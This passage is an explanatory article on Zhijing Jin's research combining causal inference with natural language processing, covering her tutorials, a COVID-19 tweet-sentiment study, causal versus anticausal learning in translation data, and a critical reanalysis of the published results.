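# Zhijing Jin's work on causality and natural language processing

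## What the programme is, and the surveys and tutorials that set it out

Causal inference is the study of what causes what, such as whether a drug cures patients or a law changes behaviour, and by how much. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems that analyse or produce human language. Causal inference developed mainly in the life and social sciences, separately from NLP, which centred on prediction. Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is one of a group of researchers who have tried to combine the two fields.

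Jin did her doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and at ETH Zürich. Her supervisors were Bernhard Schölkopf, known for his work on causality in machine learning, and Mrinmaya Sachan, who guided the NLP side, as she recalled in *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview for ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Her 2021 doctoral plan, given in ELLIS's *Zhijing Jin*, was to improve NLP models with the theory of causal inference and to apply causality and NLP together to social questions, such as how policies, public opinion and the media affect one another. She has directed the Jinesis AI Lab in Toronto since December 2024.

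### Basic causal ideas

In the slides for a talk, *Multi-Agent LLMs to Assist Causal Reasoning in Science*, Jin uses the familiar example of ice cream sales and shark attacks. The two rise together because hot weather makes people buy ice cream and swim in the sea, not because ice cream sales cause the attacks.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Here one arrow runs from hot weather to ice cream sales, and a path runs from hot weather through swimming to shark attacks. Hot weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside. A town that bans ice cream for August intervenes on sales, while a statistician who looks up weeks with low sales only observes them. In the usual notation, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of an outcome $Y$ when we observe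 $X$, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is its probability when we set $X$ ourselves.

Some invented numbers show how much an association can differ from a causal effect. Suppose half of all weeks are hot, and ice cream sales are high in 80% of hot weeks and 20% of cool ones. A shark attack happens in 10% of hot weeks and 1% of cool ones, regardless of sales. Of the weeks with high sales, 80% are hot, so the chance of an attack in such a week is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. The same calculation for weeks with low sales gives 2.8%, as if high sales roughly tripled the risk. To find out what changing sales would do, we compare weeks of the same temperature, then average over hot and cool weeks in the proportions in which they occur. The chance of an attack is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% whether sales are high or low, so sales have no effect on the risk.

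Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment. With $Z$ for the confounders, it reads

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{Z} P(Y \mid X, Z)\,P(Z).$$

Adjusting for $Z$ gives the right answer only if $Z$ blocks every path linking $X$ to $Y$ other than those through which $X$ affects $Y$, and contains nothing that $X$ affects. Data alone cannot confirm that the list of confounders is complete.

The calculation above is an example of causal effect estimation, which measures how much an outcome would change if a cause changed. It took the graph as given. Causal discovery is the task of inferring from data which variables cause which. A discovery algorithm run on the shark data would find that sales and attacks are uncorrelated among weeks of equal temperature, so it would draw no arrow between them. But a graph in which ice cream sales cause hot weather, and hot weather causes attacks, implies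 the same pattern of correlations. The algorithm needs further assumptions or some knowledge of the world to rule out that graph.

### The 2022 tutorial

In December 2022 Jin taught this material at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, with Amir Feder of Columbia University and Google and Kun Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and MBZUAI. The three-hour *CausalNLP Tutorial* (Jin, Feder and Zhang, 2022) covered what causality is, how causal thinking can help improve NLP models, and how it can help researchers discover causes in society.

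The hour on improving models started from a weakness of deep learning models, which predict well by exploiting correlations that can fail when the data change. A classifier might learn that film reviews mentioning a certain director are mostly favourable, and then misclassify hostile reviews of that director's next film. Jin and colleagues named three areas where causal ideas "might help": robustness (whether a model keeps working when its data change), fairness, and interpretability (whether people can tell why a model gives a particular answer). The session also covered domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another.

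The social applications got only twenty minutes. Typical questions were whether readers upvote online posts differently depending on the author's gender, and whether opinion on social media affected how strict COVID-19 rules became. In the exercise that followed, participants drew causal graphs for one social question and one fairness question. This is sensible practice, since every later step depends on the graph.

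For further reading, Jin and her co-teachers referred the tutorial's students to a list of papers that she had started in February 2021, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Causality4NLP_Papers*. They singled out three works from it: a general survey of learning causality from data, a paper by Schölkopf and others on recovering causal variables from raw data, and a survey of causal inference in NLP led by Feder.

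### The survey by Feder and colleagues

That last survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2022), is the standard overview of the area. Feder, Keith and colleagues found the research scattered across disciplines, without shared definitions or benchmark datasets, and tried to consolidate it. The survey often comes up alongside Jin's work, but she is not one of its 13 authors. She is connected to it because she taught with Feder and recommended it to students.

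Much of the survey concerns the estimation of causal effects when some of the data are text. Text can play three roles there:

- **Treatment.** The text is the cause. A charity wants to know whether a more personal letter brings in more donations.
- **Outcome.** The text is the effect. A school wants to know whether a new course changes how pupils write.
- **A means of removing confounding.** A doctor's notes may record how ill a patient looked, which affected both the choice of drug and the chance of recovery. A researcher who extracts that information from the notes can adjust for it.

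In all these cases, someone first has to turn the text into a variable, usually with an NLP model, and the model's errors then carry over into the causal estimate. When Jin and colleagues gave their tutorial, it was still an open problem how badly these errors distort the estimate. They mentioned that NLP methods have poor accuracy in languages with little data and tend to pass on biases.

Feder and colleagues also consider how causal ideas can, in turn, help NLP. For robustness, researchers hope to train models on relationships that stay the same from one setting to the next. For fairness, they can ask whether a system would have treated an applicant differently if only the applicant's gender had been different. For interpretability, they can change one concept in the input and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence that the concept affects the output than a correlation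 between the two.

A survey or tutorial of this kind can show that a field has a vocabulary, a set of recognised problems and people working on them, but only direct comparisons can show whether causal methods do better than ordinary ones.

### Text inside a causal estimate: Twitter and COVID-19 rules

Jin, Peng and colleagues (2021) had already tried out the social side of the programme in *Mining the Cause of Political Decision-Making from Social Media*, where they asked whether the tone of tweets about US state governors affected the governors' social distancing policies. The treatment is the sentiment that a model detects in the text of the tweets.

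They started from 1.44 billion tweets about COVID-19, sent between January 2020 and April 2021, and kept the 10.4 million that tagged, replied to or retweeted a governor, reasoning that governors and their staff had probably seen some of these. A classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model, labelled each tweet positive, neutral or negative. To measure the outcome, annotators went through the executive orders of all 50 states and scored 838 policies from 0 (nearly everything open) to 5 (a strict stay-at-home order). They then related each change in score to the average sentiment of the preceding 14 days.

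Jin and colleagues controlled for ten possible confounders. Two of them varied over time: new cases per head and the unemployment rate. The other eight described the state or its governor:

- the state's population and how urban it was
- Donald Trump's share of its 2016 vote
- whether its legislature sat full-time
- the governor's party
- whether the governor was an ally of Trump
- whether the governor would run for re-election
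- how many Twitter followers the governor had

They began with a plain regression to see which variables predict policy changes. Its error (the mean squared gap between predicted and actual change) was 0.368 with all eleven variables and 0.369 with only sentiment, case numbers and unemployment. Removing sentiment from either version raised the error by 0.032, so sentiment carried some information that the other variables did not. Unemployment mattered more, since adding it to a model with sentiment alone cut the error from 0.618 to 0.407.

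For the causal question Jin and colleagues applied the backdoor formula with the ten confounders as $Z$. For each state they computed

$$\beta = E[Y \mid do(X = 1)] - E[Y \mid do(X = -1)],$$

the expected policy change under positive sentiment minus the expected change under negative sentiment. Colorado came out highest at 4.29. Massachusetts, Florida, Texas and South Dakota followed, all between 1.05 and 1.16, and Arizona, Pennsylvania and Alabama were among the states close to zero. Jin and colleagues took a high value as a sign that policy followed the public mood, which could happen in opposite ways. Massachusetts had strict rules that most people supported, and Florida had loose rules and a population that disliked restrictions.

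The estimates for individual states are unreliable because each uses only about 17 policies, which is very few for an estimate with ten confounders. Montana's $\beta$ rose by 9.39 between the first three months of the pandemic and the period after, although the policy scale has only five points. In an appendix, the team tried difference-in-differences, a method that relates changes in sentiment from one step to the next to changes in policy. It ranked Colorado, Kentucky, Wyoming, Oregon and North Carolina highest. Only Colorado is in the top five by both methods. The finding that sentiment helps to predict policy is better supported than any of the rankings, but even that relationship was "relatively mild" across all 50 states taken together.

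Measurement error is another worry. On 500 tweets that a person had labelled, the classifier was right 60% of the time, compared with 23% for TextBlob, the tool most studies of COVID-19 tweets had used. Many of the errors cancel out when averaged over groups of tweets. But the model often mistook the phrase "increased positive cases" for positive sentiment, and averaging probably does not remove that error. Rising case numbers would then make the public mood seem more positive than it was, just when governors had reason to tighten the rules. Controlling for case numbers should remove part of this false link between sentiment and policy, though perhaps not all.

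No observational study of this design can rule out hidden confounders or reverse causation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders may remain. Eight of their ten confounders are constant within a state, so only case numbers and unemployment can account for events that changed both tweets and policy in a state over time. Such events could have included new federal guidance, a shortage of hospital beds or a neighbouring governor's decision. Policy can also affect tweets, because policies change what people think of their governor and a lockdown that everyone expects next week will influence what they tweet this week. A randomised experiment would settle the matter, but researchers cannot randomly assign public sentiment to states.

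### The turn to large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Jin's doctoral plan of 2021 contains no mention of LLMs. By the time she finished her thesis in 2024 they had moved to the front of it. Jin (2025), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, the version she later posted online, arranged her work in four parts:

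1. how well LLMs perform causal inference
2. the mechanisms inside LLMs that produce their answers
3. what causal and anticausal learning (predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects) mean for NLP tasks
4. applications to social questions, among them the COVID-19 study

The parts on causal learning and social questions carry out the two aims of 2021, and the 2021 paper on the causal direction of data collection belongs with them. The parts on LLMs are new. The original plan used causality as theory for building better models, while the work on LLMs also treats it as an ability that researchers can test for in a model.

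Her teaching changed in the same way. *Causality for Large Language Models*, a tutorial that Jin and Garrido (2024) gave at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, covered how causal inference could improve the performance, interpretability and robustness of LLMs, and included a panel discussion with Yoshua Bengio. The abstract mentions three paradigms for research on causality and LLMs without naming them. According to Area Science Park's *Do LLMs reason causally, and can we causally understand them?* (2025), half of a talk that Jin gave in Trieste the following year was about making LLMs better at causal reasoning, and the other half was about using causal methods to interpret their internal mechanisms.

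For a workshop at the same NeurIPS, Leeb, Choi and colleagues (2024) divided the subject in more detail. Their *Causality and Large Models* distinguished four directions: assessing how well large models reason about causes, using causal ideas to improve the models, using the models to help with causal inference and discovery, and studying the causal structure of the models' own workings. Jin was not among the twelve organisers, but CALM Workshop's *Workshop Schedule & Format* (2024) lists her as one of six panellists, and one of her papers, on gender bias in LLMs, won a best paper award there. She co-organised a separate NeurIPS workshop that year on causal representation learning.

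Her role had been smaller at the *First Workshop on Causal Inference & NLP* in 2021, where she co-wrote one accepted paper, the COVID-19 study, and did not sit on the panel. The 13 people who wrote the Feder survey edited that workshop's proceedings with Uri Shalit.

In April 2026 Jin, Dominik Janzing, Amit Sharma and Kun Zhang organised a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Causality and Large Language Models* lists two objectives for the programme. The first was to use the knowledge about the world in large language models (LLMs) for causal analysis, for example to propose a causal graph that a statistician would otherwise have to get from experts. The second was to use causal principles to improve how LLMs reason. Other researchers' surveys divide along similar lines. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*,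 by Liu, Xu and colleagues, reviews work that evaluates or improves LLMs from a causal point of view, while Ma's *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* reviews LLMs as tools for causal inference.

LLMs learn from observational data, meaning text that people happened to write, and they often answer questions about cause and effect correctly. The four Dagstuhl organisers also asked the more basic question of whether those answers come from causal reasoning or from memorised text.

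## Causal direction in text data: the theory and the controlled tests

Most training examples in NLP pair an input with the output a model should learn to produce, such as an English sentence with its Spanish translation. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) argued that which half people wrote first affects how well common training methods work. That first half is usually the cause, and the half produced from it is the effect.

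### Causal and anticausal tasks

A typical collection of English-Spanish sentence pairs includes some translated from English into Spanish and others translated from Spanish into English. When the English came first, changing a word of it before translation would change the Spanish, but editing the finished Spanish would not change the English. The English is therefore the cause in the interventional sense. Developers normally train on all the pairs together.

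A model trained to translate English into Spanish learns to predict an effect from its cause if the English text was written first and the Spanish was translated from it. This is causal learning. If the Spanish was written first, the model learns to predict the cause from the effect, which is anticausal learning. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues introduced this distinction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), using handwritten digit recognition as an example of an anticausal task. A writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a model that recognises the digit predicts a cause from its effect.

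Knowing which text came first is not quite enough to settle the causal direction, because the later text must also derive from the earlier one. If translators put a German speech into both English and Spanish, the German original is a confounder and neither translation causes the other.

Jin and colleagues sorted common NLP tasks by how researchers usually collect the data. Summarisation is causal, since someone reads an article and then writes the summary. So are parsing and tagging (marking up the grammar of a sentence), describing structured data in words, and extracting facts from a text. They counted two tasks as anticausal: inferring an attribute of the author from a text, and inferring a reviewer's opinion of a product from the review. In both, something about the author came first and shaped the text. Jin later allowed in her thesis that the review task can be either causal or anticausal,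 since some people may arrive at a rating only by writing out the good and bad points.

The dataset determines the causal direction of five other tasks: machine translation, question answering, question generation, text style transfer and intent classification. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators received a passage and made up questions about it. The answer came first, so answering the questions is anticausal. For Natural Questions, annotators looked for answers to queries that people had already typed into a search engine, so the same task is causal. Intent classification is anticausal if writers state their intent before they write, and causal if other people label the finished text.

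### From independent mechanisms to two predictions

The theory rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM). For two variables, this means that the distribution of the cause, $P(C)$, carries no information about the mechanism $P(E \mid C)$ that turns the cause into its effect. The cause and effect can still be strongly related, as an English sentence and its Spanish translation are, but what English speakers choose to say is independent of how a translator renders any given sentence. For example, a parliament could replace its translators without changing the speeches, or replace its members without changing how the translators work.

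This independence usually fails in the reverse direction. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_{c} P(E \mid c)\,P(c).$$

Both $P(E)$ and $P(C \mid E)$ depend on $P(C)$ and $P(E \mid C)$, so each can carry information about the other. Schölkopf and colleagues worked out what this implies for two ways of training a model, and Jin and colleagues then applied those implications to text.

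Semi-supervised learning (SSL) trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled inputs. The goal is a better estimate of $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output, but unlabelled inputs directly improve only the estimate of $P(X)$. In a causal task, $X$ is the cause, so $P(X)$ contains nothing useful about $P(Y \mid X)$ and the extra inputs should not help. Unparsed sentences, for example, contain no information about the rules linguists will use to annotate them. In an anticausal task, $Y$ is the cause, and the extra inputs may help. If opinions shape reviews, for instance, favourable and hostile reviews will use different words, so a large set of unlabelled reviews will tend to fall into two groups. A few labelled reviews are then enough to identify which group is which.

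ICM also implies that domain adaptation (DA), where a model has to work on a new kind of data, should work better on causal tasks. This is because a change in the cause gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. For example, if parliament moves from debating fisheries to debating banks, the English sentences change, but the way to translate a given sentence should stay the same.

An invented example shows what can go wrong in an anticausal task. Suppose the word "surprising" occurs in 20% of favourable reviews and 10% of hostile ones. On a website where half the reviews are favourable, a review with this word is favourable with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 67%. On a website where only 20% are favourable, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08), or 33%. People with a given opinion write the same way on both websites, but the rule for inferring opinions from words differs.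 The share of reviews containing the word also differs, at 15% on the first website and 12% on the second.

The argument about DA is looser than the one about SSL. If the mechanism stays the same, the old model may keep working, which leaves less to gain from adapting it. Schölkopf and colleagues noted that adaptation can still be necessary, for instance because a model trained on limited data may settle on a simple rule that fits where the old inputs were common but fails where the new ones are. They also described ways to adapt in the anticausal direction under extra assumptions. In the example above, a developer who knew the new share of favourable reviews could correct the model with Bayes' rule.

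They checked only the SSL prediction, using results that three other teams had published on mostly numerical data. The clearest comparison was for regression, which predicts a number. They sorted the datasets by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The classification results showed the same pattern but included only four causal datasets, and they relied on their own judgement to sort the datasets.

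Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) later provided some mathematical support in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*. They analysed the simple case where the effect is an exact, invertible function of the cause, and proved that unlabelled data help there only in the anticausal direction. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) report in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* that there is now also a proof for a class of parametric models. Both cases are much simpler than human translation.

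### Testing the principle by compression

ICM originally concerned physical mechanisms, and it is not obvious that people who write and translate behave in the same way. Jin and colleagues tested this with a precise form of the principle that goes back to Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In these terms ICM reads

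$$K(P_{C,E}) \overset{+}{=} K(P_C) + K(P_{E \mid C}) \overset{+}{\leq} K(P_E) + K(P_{C \mid E}).$$

The plus signs mean that the relations hold up to a constant, which depends on the machine running the programs. The equality holds because the cause and the mechanism share no information, so a joint description is no shorter than two separate ones. In the reverse order, the two parts may share information, which separate descriptions would repeat.

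No program can compute $K$ in general. Finding the shortest program would mean knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and no general method can determine that. Lossless compression does give an upper bound, and researchers had already used it to tell cause from effect in simpler data, for example in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017). Jin and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL), the length of the shortest code found for a dataset. They split each dataset into ten blocks, from 0.1% of the sentences in the first to 50% in the last, and added up the cost of transmitting them:

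1. The first block goes out without the help of a model. Each word costs $\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 32,768 words costs 15 bits per word.
2. A model trains on the first block and predicts the second. Text to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word predicted with probability one half costs one bit.
3. The model trains on everything sent so far, predicts the next block, and so on.

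A model that learns quickly gives a short code. Jin and her colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, for a text on its own and Marian, a translation system, for a text given its translation.

The test also needs sentence pairs whose translation direction is known. Jin and colleagues built a corpus called CausalMT from European Parliament proceedings, which record the speaker's language, and from the news site Global Voices, which labels translated articles. It has 81,000 pairs in each direction for English and Spanish, 16,000 for English and French, and 15,000 for Spanish and French. The code lengths below are in kilobits, rounded. The causal total is the length for the original alone plus the length for the translation given the original. The reverse total is the length for the translation alone plus the length for the original given the translation.

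| Original → translation | Original alone | Translation alone | Translation given original | Original given translation | Causal total | Reverse total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 47 | 106 | 2,034 | 2,321 | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 113 | 56 | 3,290 | 3,534 | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 21 | 54 | 504 | 536 | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 54 | 22 | 705 | 681 | 759 | 703 |
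| Spanish → French | 58 | 56 | 701 | 756 | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 56 | 54 | 665 | 707 | 721 | 761 |

The causal total is shorter in five of the six datasets, as ICM implies, and longer for French to English. Jin and colleagues suggested that the small size of the datasets, or confounding through shared grammar and meaning, might explain the exception. They knew of no established way to test the differences for statistical significance. If each result were a coin toss, the causal total would be shorter in five or more of the six datasets about 11% of the time.

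The separate columns show that English, encoded on its own, has a shorter code than the other language in all four rows that include it, whether it is the original or the translation. This difference has nothing to do with causal direction, and a likely reason for it is that GPT-2 learned mostly from English text. It helps the prediction when English is the original and hurts it when English is the translation, a problem that Jin and colleagues do not discuss. The difference accounts for about half of the 65-kilobit gap in favour of the prediction for English to French, and more than half of the 56-kilobit gap against it for French to English.

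The code lengths for single texts are also implausibly small. The Spanish translations of 81,000 English sentences come to 106 kilobits, or 1.3 bits per sentence, but even one unpredictable word takes more bits than that. A translation should take fewer bits to encode given the original, but here it takes 19 times as many. The two kinds of code length do not seem to be on the same scale, so it is unclear what their sum means. Jin reprinted the table unchanged in her thesis.

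The conditional lengths (one text given the other) are a cleaner test, although Jin and colleagues do not read the table this way either. When the English came first, Spanish given English has the shorter code, at 2,034 kilobits against 2,321 for English given Spanish. When the Spanish came first, English given Spanish is shorter, at 3,290 against 3,534. In both cases the translation given the original has the shorter code, so the difference is not due to one language being easier to predict. Spanish and French show the same reversal. English and French do not, since French given English is shorter whichever text came first. Two of the three language pairs therefore fit the prediction. Even in those two, translators may write plainer and more predictable text than the original writers, which would produce the same reversal without ICM.

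A further difficulty is that the formula concerns distributions, while the test compresses actual sentences. For any two strings of data $x$ and $y$,

$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \overset{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, point out that this symmetry makes it impossible to read off the direction without a further independence assumption. An ideal compressor would find both orders equally long. The gaps in the table therefore depend on what GPT-2 and Marian happen to learn quickly, which may or may not track the causal structure.

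### The cipher experiment

Besides surveying published results, Jin and colleagues ran an SSL experiment on artificial data whose causal direction they set themselves. They encrypted English sentences with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so the cipher has no direction of its own. They created one by adding noise to one side and treating that side as the effect. The noise masked random words, shuffled part of a sentence, moved its ending to the front and inserted random characters, each with a probability of 5%.

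They then trained models to translate in both directions, with and without SSL, and scored them with BLEU. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a model's output also occur in a reference text, and penalizes output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Cause → effect | Task | BLEU without SSL | Gain from SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
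| English → cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher → English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher → English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The difference is very large and in the predicted direction. It barely changes when English and the cipher swap places, so it cannot come from English being easier than the cipher. The anticausal models started lower, so they had more room to improve, but they also finished far ahead, at about 46 points against 21.

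The design may account for much of this result, however. Because the cipher is symmetric, the only difference between cause and effect here is that the cause is clean text and the effect is noisy. In the causal direction, the model must produce noisy text from clean text, and it can't learn from any amount of data which words the noise will affect. This limits the score any causal model can reach, although with so little noise the limit is probably well above 21.

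The choice of SSL method is a bigger concern. Jin and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns by restoring damaged text. The anticausal task consists of decoding the text and removing the noise, so the extra training gives the model direct practice at half of the task. A defender of ICM could reply that this is the mechanism the theory describes, since the noisy texts do contain information about how to recover the clean ones. It would still be useful to repeat the experiment with a method that does no denoising, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs. The experiment shows that the asymmetry can occur in a text-like task, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in human translation, which does not involve scrambling words at random.

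### Where the principle can fail

Confounding is the most obvious threat. In a corpus that mixes parliamentary speeches with news articles, the source of a text affects both which English sentences occur and how they are translated, because each institution has its own house style. The inputs then carry some information about the mechanism, so unlabelled inputs can help even in a causal task. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) reply that ICM remains useful when confounding is weak, and that some causes, such as a patient's age, are fairly safe from it. It is hard to think of a text that is similarly safe. Jin and colleagues accept that confounding may shrink the difference between causal and anticausal tasks.

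People may also adapt to one another. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who knows her pupils and adjusts her questions to them, so that the questions carry information about the answers. Annotators might likewise develop conventions suited to the sentences they see after working through thousands of similar ones. ICM holds only approximately, and it is more plausible when the two people do not know each other, so search queries fit the principle better than classroom questions do.

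A more technical objection is that unlabelled data can reduce error in the causal direction even if ICM holds exactly, when the model is too simple for the true relationship. Suppose that $Y = X^2$ and the model can only fit straight lines. If most inputs lie near 1, the best line is close to $2X - 1$, and if most lie near 3, it is close to $6X - 9$. Unlabelled inputs show where the line has to fit well, even though they contain no information about the curve. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also cite proofs that SSL can improve on purely supervised learning in certain settings regardless of causal direction.

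They answer that in a causal task, knowing $P(X)$ does not improve the estimate of $P(Y \mid X)$ at any particular input, but it can lower the average error over all inputs. This distinction preserves the theory but limits what it predicts in practice, because NLP researchers nearly always report averages, such as accuracy or BLEU, and no practical model captures language exactly. For such scores, the theory supports the claim that unlabelled inputs should help less in causal tasks, but it does not rule out some benefit.

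Many real tasks also have inputs of both kinds. A doctor, for example, predicts a disease from its causes (risk factors) and its effects (symptoms). von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that under ICM the useful information in unlabelled data then lies in $P(X_E \mid X_C)$, the distribution of the effects given the causes. They built a method on this idea and tested it on three artificial and two medical datasets, where it was the only SSL method in their comparison that beat ordinary logistic regression on all five. Jin and colleagues left the equivalent problem in NLP to future work.

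All of these arguments assume that a developer trains a separate model on data from one causal direction. LLMs do not fit that description because, as Jin notes in her thesis, their training data can mix both directions, and people now get predictions by prompting an already trained model.

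## Causal direction in text data: published results, translation and reviews

Before LLMs, NLP researchers usually trained a separate model for each task and published many reports of how much SSL or DA had helped. Jin and colleagues used these reports to test their two predictions from ICM, that SSL should help mainly in anticausal tasks and that DA should work better in causal ones.

### The meta-analysis

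For each published result, Jin and her coauthors took the score of a model that used the technique and subtracted the score of a comparable model that did not.

| Technique | Causal results | Mean gain (standard deviation) | Anticausal results | Mean gain (standard deviation) | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 55 | 0.04 (4.23) | 50 | 1.70 (2.05) | 0.011 |
| DA | 22 | 5.18 (6.57) | 11 | 1.26 (1.79) | 0.023 |

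Both differences go the way Jin and colleagues predicted. The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error and allows the two groups to have different spreads. Anyone can recompute the test from the table. For SSL,

$$t = \frac{1.70 - 0.04}{\sqrt{4.23^2/55 + 2.05^2/50}} = \frac{1.66}{0.640} = 2.59.$$

With about 80 degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.011, as published. For DA, the same formula gives 3.92 / 1.501 = 2.61 with about 26 degrees of freedom, so p should be 0.015, not 0.023. Rounding error is too small to explain the difference, but both values are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

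The standard deviation of the SSL gains is also twice as large for causal tasks as for anticausal tasks. If unlabelled inputs were simply useless in causal tasks, the gains there should all be close to zero. SSL can do harm, for instance when a model trains on its own mistakes, so the mean gain of 0.04 in causal tasks may be an average of real gains and real losses.

Whether causal direction explains the difference in means depends on how Jin and colleagues chose the results. For SSL, they took papers cited in a review by Anders Søgaard and added others from task leaderboards, which mostly list methods that worked. Negative results seem to have been published mainly for certain tasks. Of the six works they cite for negative SSL results, five are about parsing or tagging, which are causal tasks. If failed experiments on sentiment classification were not published, the anticausal average is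 too high. Jin and colleagues concede that selection bias is possible and that the amount of research on each task may have exaggerated the difference.

The test also treats all 105 SSL results as independent, although NLP papers often report several results from similar models. If each paper had contributed three results with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of each mean would double, $t$ would fall to 1.8, and p would rise to about 0.07.

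The causal and anticausal tasks also differ in type. The two tasks that Jin and colleagues classify as clearly anticausal assign a whole text to a category, while their causal tasks mostly produce a structure or a new text, with many chances for error in each example. SSL might work better for simple categories regardless of causal direction. The metrics differ too, and a point of BLEU is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. A comparison within one task would avoid both problems, for example between question-answering datasets in which the question came first and those in which the answer came first.

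The DA result is harder to interpret because it measures the gain over an unadapted model, and adaptation should help less when the mechanism is stable. A larger gain in causal tasks is therefore weak support for ICM and might even count against it. Jin and colleagues also excluded translation studies that dealt with unknown words, arguing that the mechanism may change there. The exclusion is reasonable in theory, but they made it knowing which result they expected.

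Nobody appears to have published a replication of the meta-analysis.

### Original and translated text

Translation allows a better comparison because the same two languages supply both causal and anticausal data. Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Original or Translated?*, expanded the CausalMT corpus to five language pairs of European Parliament text, with 92,000 to 248,000 training pairs in each direction. Translated text differs recognisably from original text, and linguists call these differences translationese. In this corpus, 14.9% of the English samples translated from Spanish contained the passive voice, compared with 11.5% of the English originals.

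Their first experiment varied the share of training data that human translators had produced in the same direction as the model. A German-to-English model trained only on German originals and their translations scored 31.3 BLEU on test sentences that were originally German and 27.1 on sentences originally English. A model trained only on English originals scored 24.7 and 35.9. Each model did best on test data produced in the same direction as its training data, and switching the training data changed the scores by 7 to 9 points. The pattern also held, with some exceptions, on news text, so parliamentary subject matter cannot be the whole explanation. (The published table prints the same scores for English and French as for English and Spanish. Other figures in the paper show that they belong to Spanish.)

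Zhang and Toral found in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) that human judges give translation systems inflated scores when the input is itself a translation. Graham and Haddow recommended dropping such inputs from test sets in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019). However, Ni and colleagues found that these inputs are no longer easier than original text when at least three quarters of the training data was translated in the same direction as the model translates. They advise reporting scores for both kinds of input, along with the direction of the training data.

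The second experiment is closer to the theory. Ni and colleagues asked whether causal training data gives a better model when the test set is half causal and half anticausal. Speakers of different languages may talk about different things and at different lengths, so the team used a form of backdoor adjustment: they paired each sentence in one corpus with a sentence of similar content and length in the other, and trained only on the paired sentences. They reported six positive effects and four negative ones, the largest being 12.25 BLEU for Spanish to English.

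They describe each effect as a difference between average scores on the two halves, but eight of the ten published figures are differences between sums, so they are twice as large as they should be. The table below gives all ten as differences between averages. A positive number means causal training data gave the better model.

| Task | Effect (BLEU) | Reverse task | Effect (BLEU) | Mean of the two |
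|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | +1.6 | German → English | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| French → German | +2.8 | German → French | −1.8 | 0.5 |
| French → English | +0.7 | English → French | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| French → Spanish | +2.9 | Spanish → French | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Spanish → English | +12.3 | English → Spanish | +3.5 | 7.9 |

In the first four rows, the sign flips when the task is reversed, as we would expect if one corpus were better training material for both tasks. For instance, the corpus of English originals with German translations gave the better model in both tasks, although it is causal data for only one of them. Ni and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix, linking the better corpus to the relative lengths of its two texts. Averaging the two tasks roughly cancels this advantage and leaves a benefit from causal data of 0.3 to 0.8 BLEU, which is small given that every score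 comes from a single training run.

The apparently much stronger evidence in the last row may be due to one training run that went badly. Matching halved the data for English and Spanish. The causal Spanish-to-English model fell only slightly, from an average of 36.6 BLEU to 35.7, while the anticausal model lost the same amount of data and fell from 36.3 to 23.5. Repeating the run with a few different random seeds would show whether the drop is real.

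Ni and colleagues also tried self-training on the model's own translations of unlabelled sentences. The unlabelled sentences were all originals, which are causes, so under ICM they should not help a model translate other originals. Yet self-training raised the score on that task for seven of the ten language combinations, and the average gain across all ten was 1.2 BLEU. On test inputs that were themselves translations, the average gain was 1.0. These results do not fit the SSL prediction well, but they are not a clean test of it, because the labelled data mixed both directions and a proper anticausal comparison would have used unlabelled translations.

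### Choosing a penalty for a classifier

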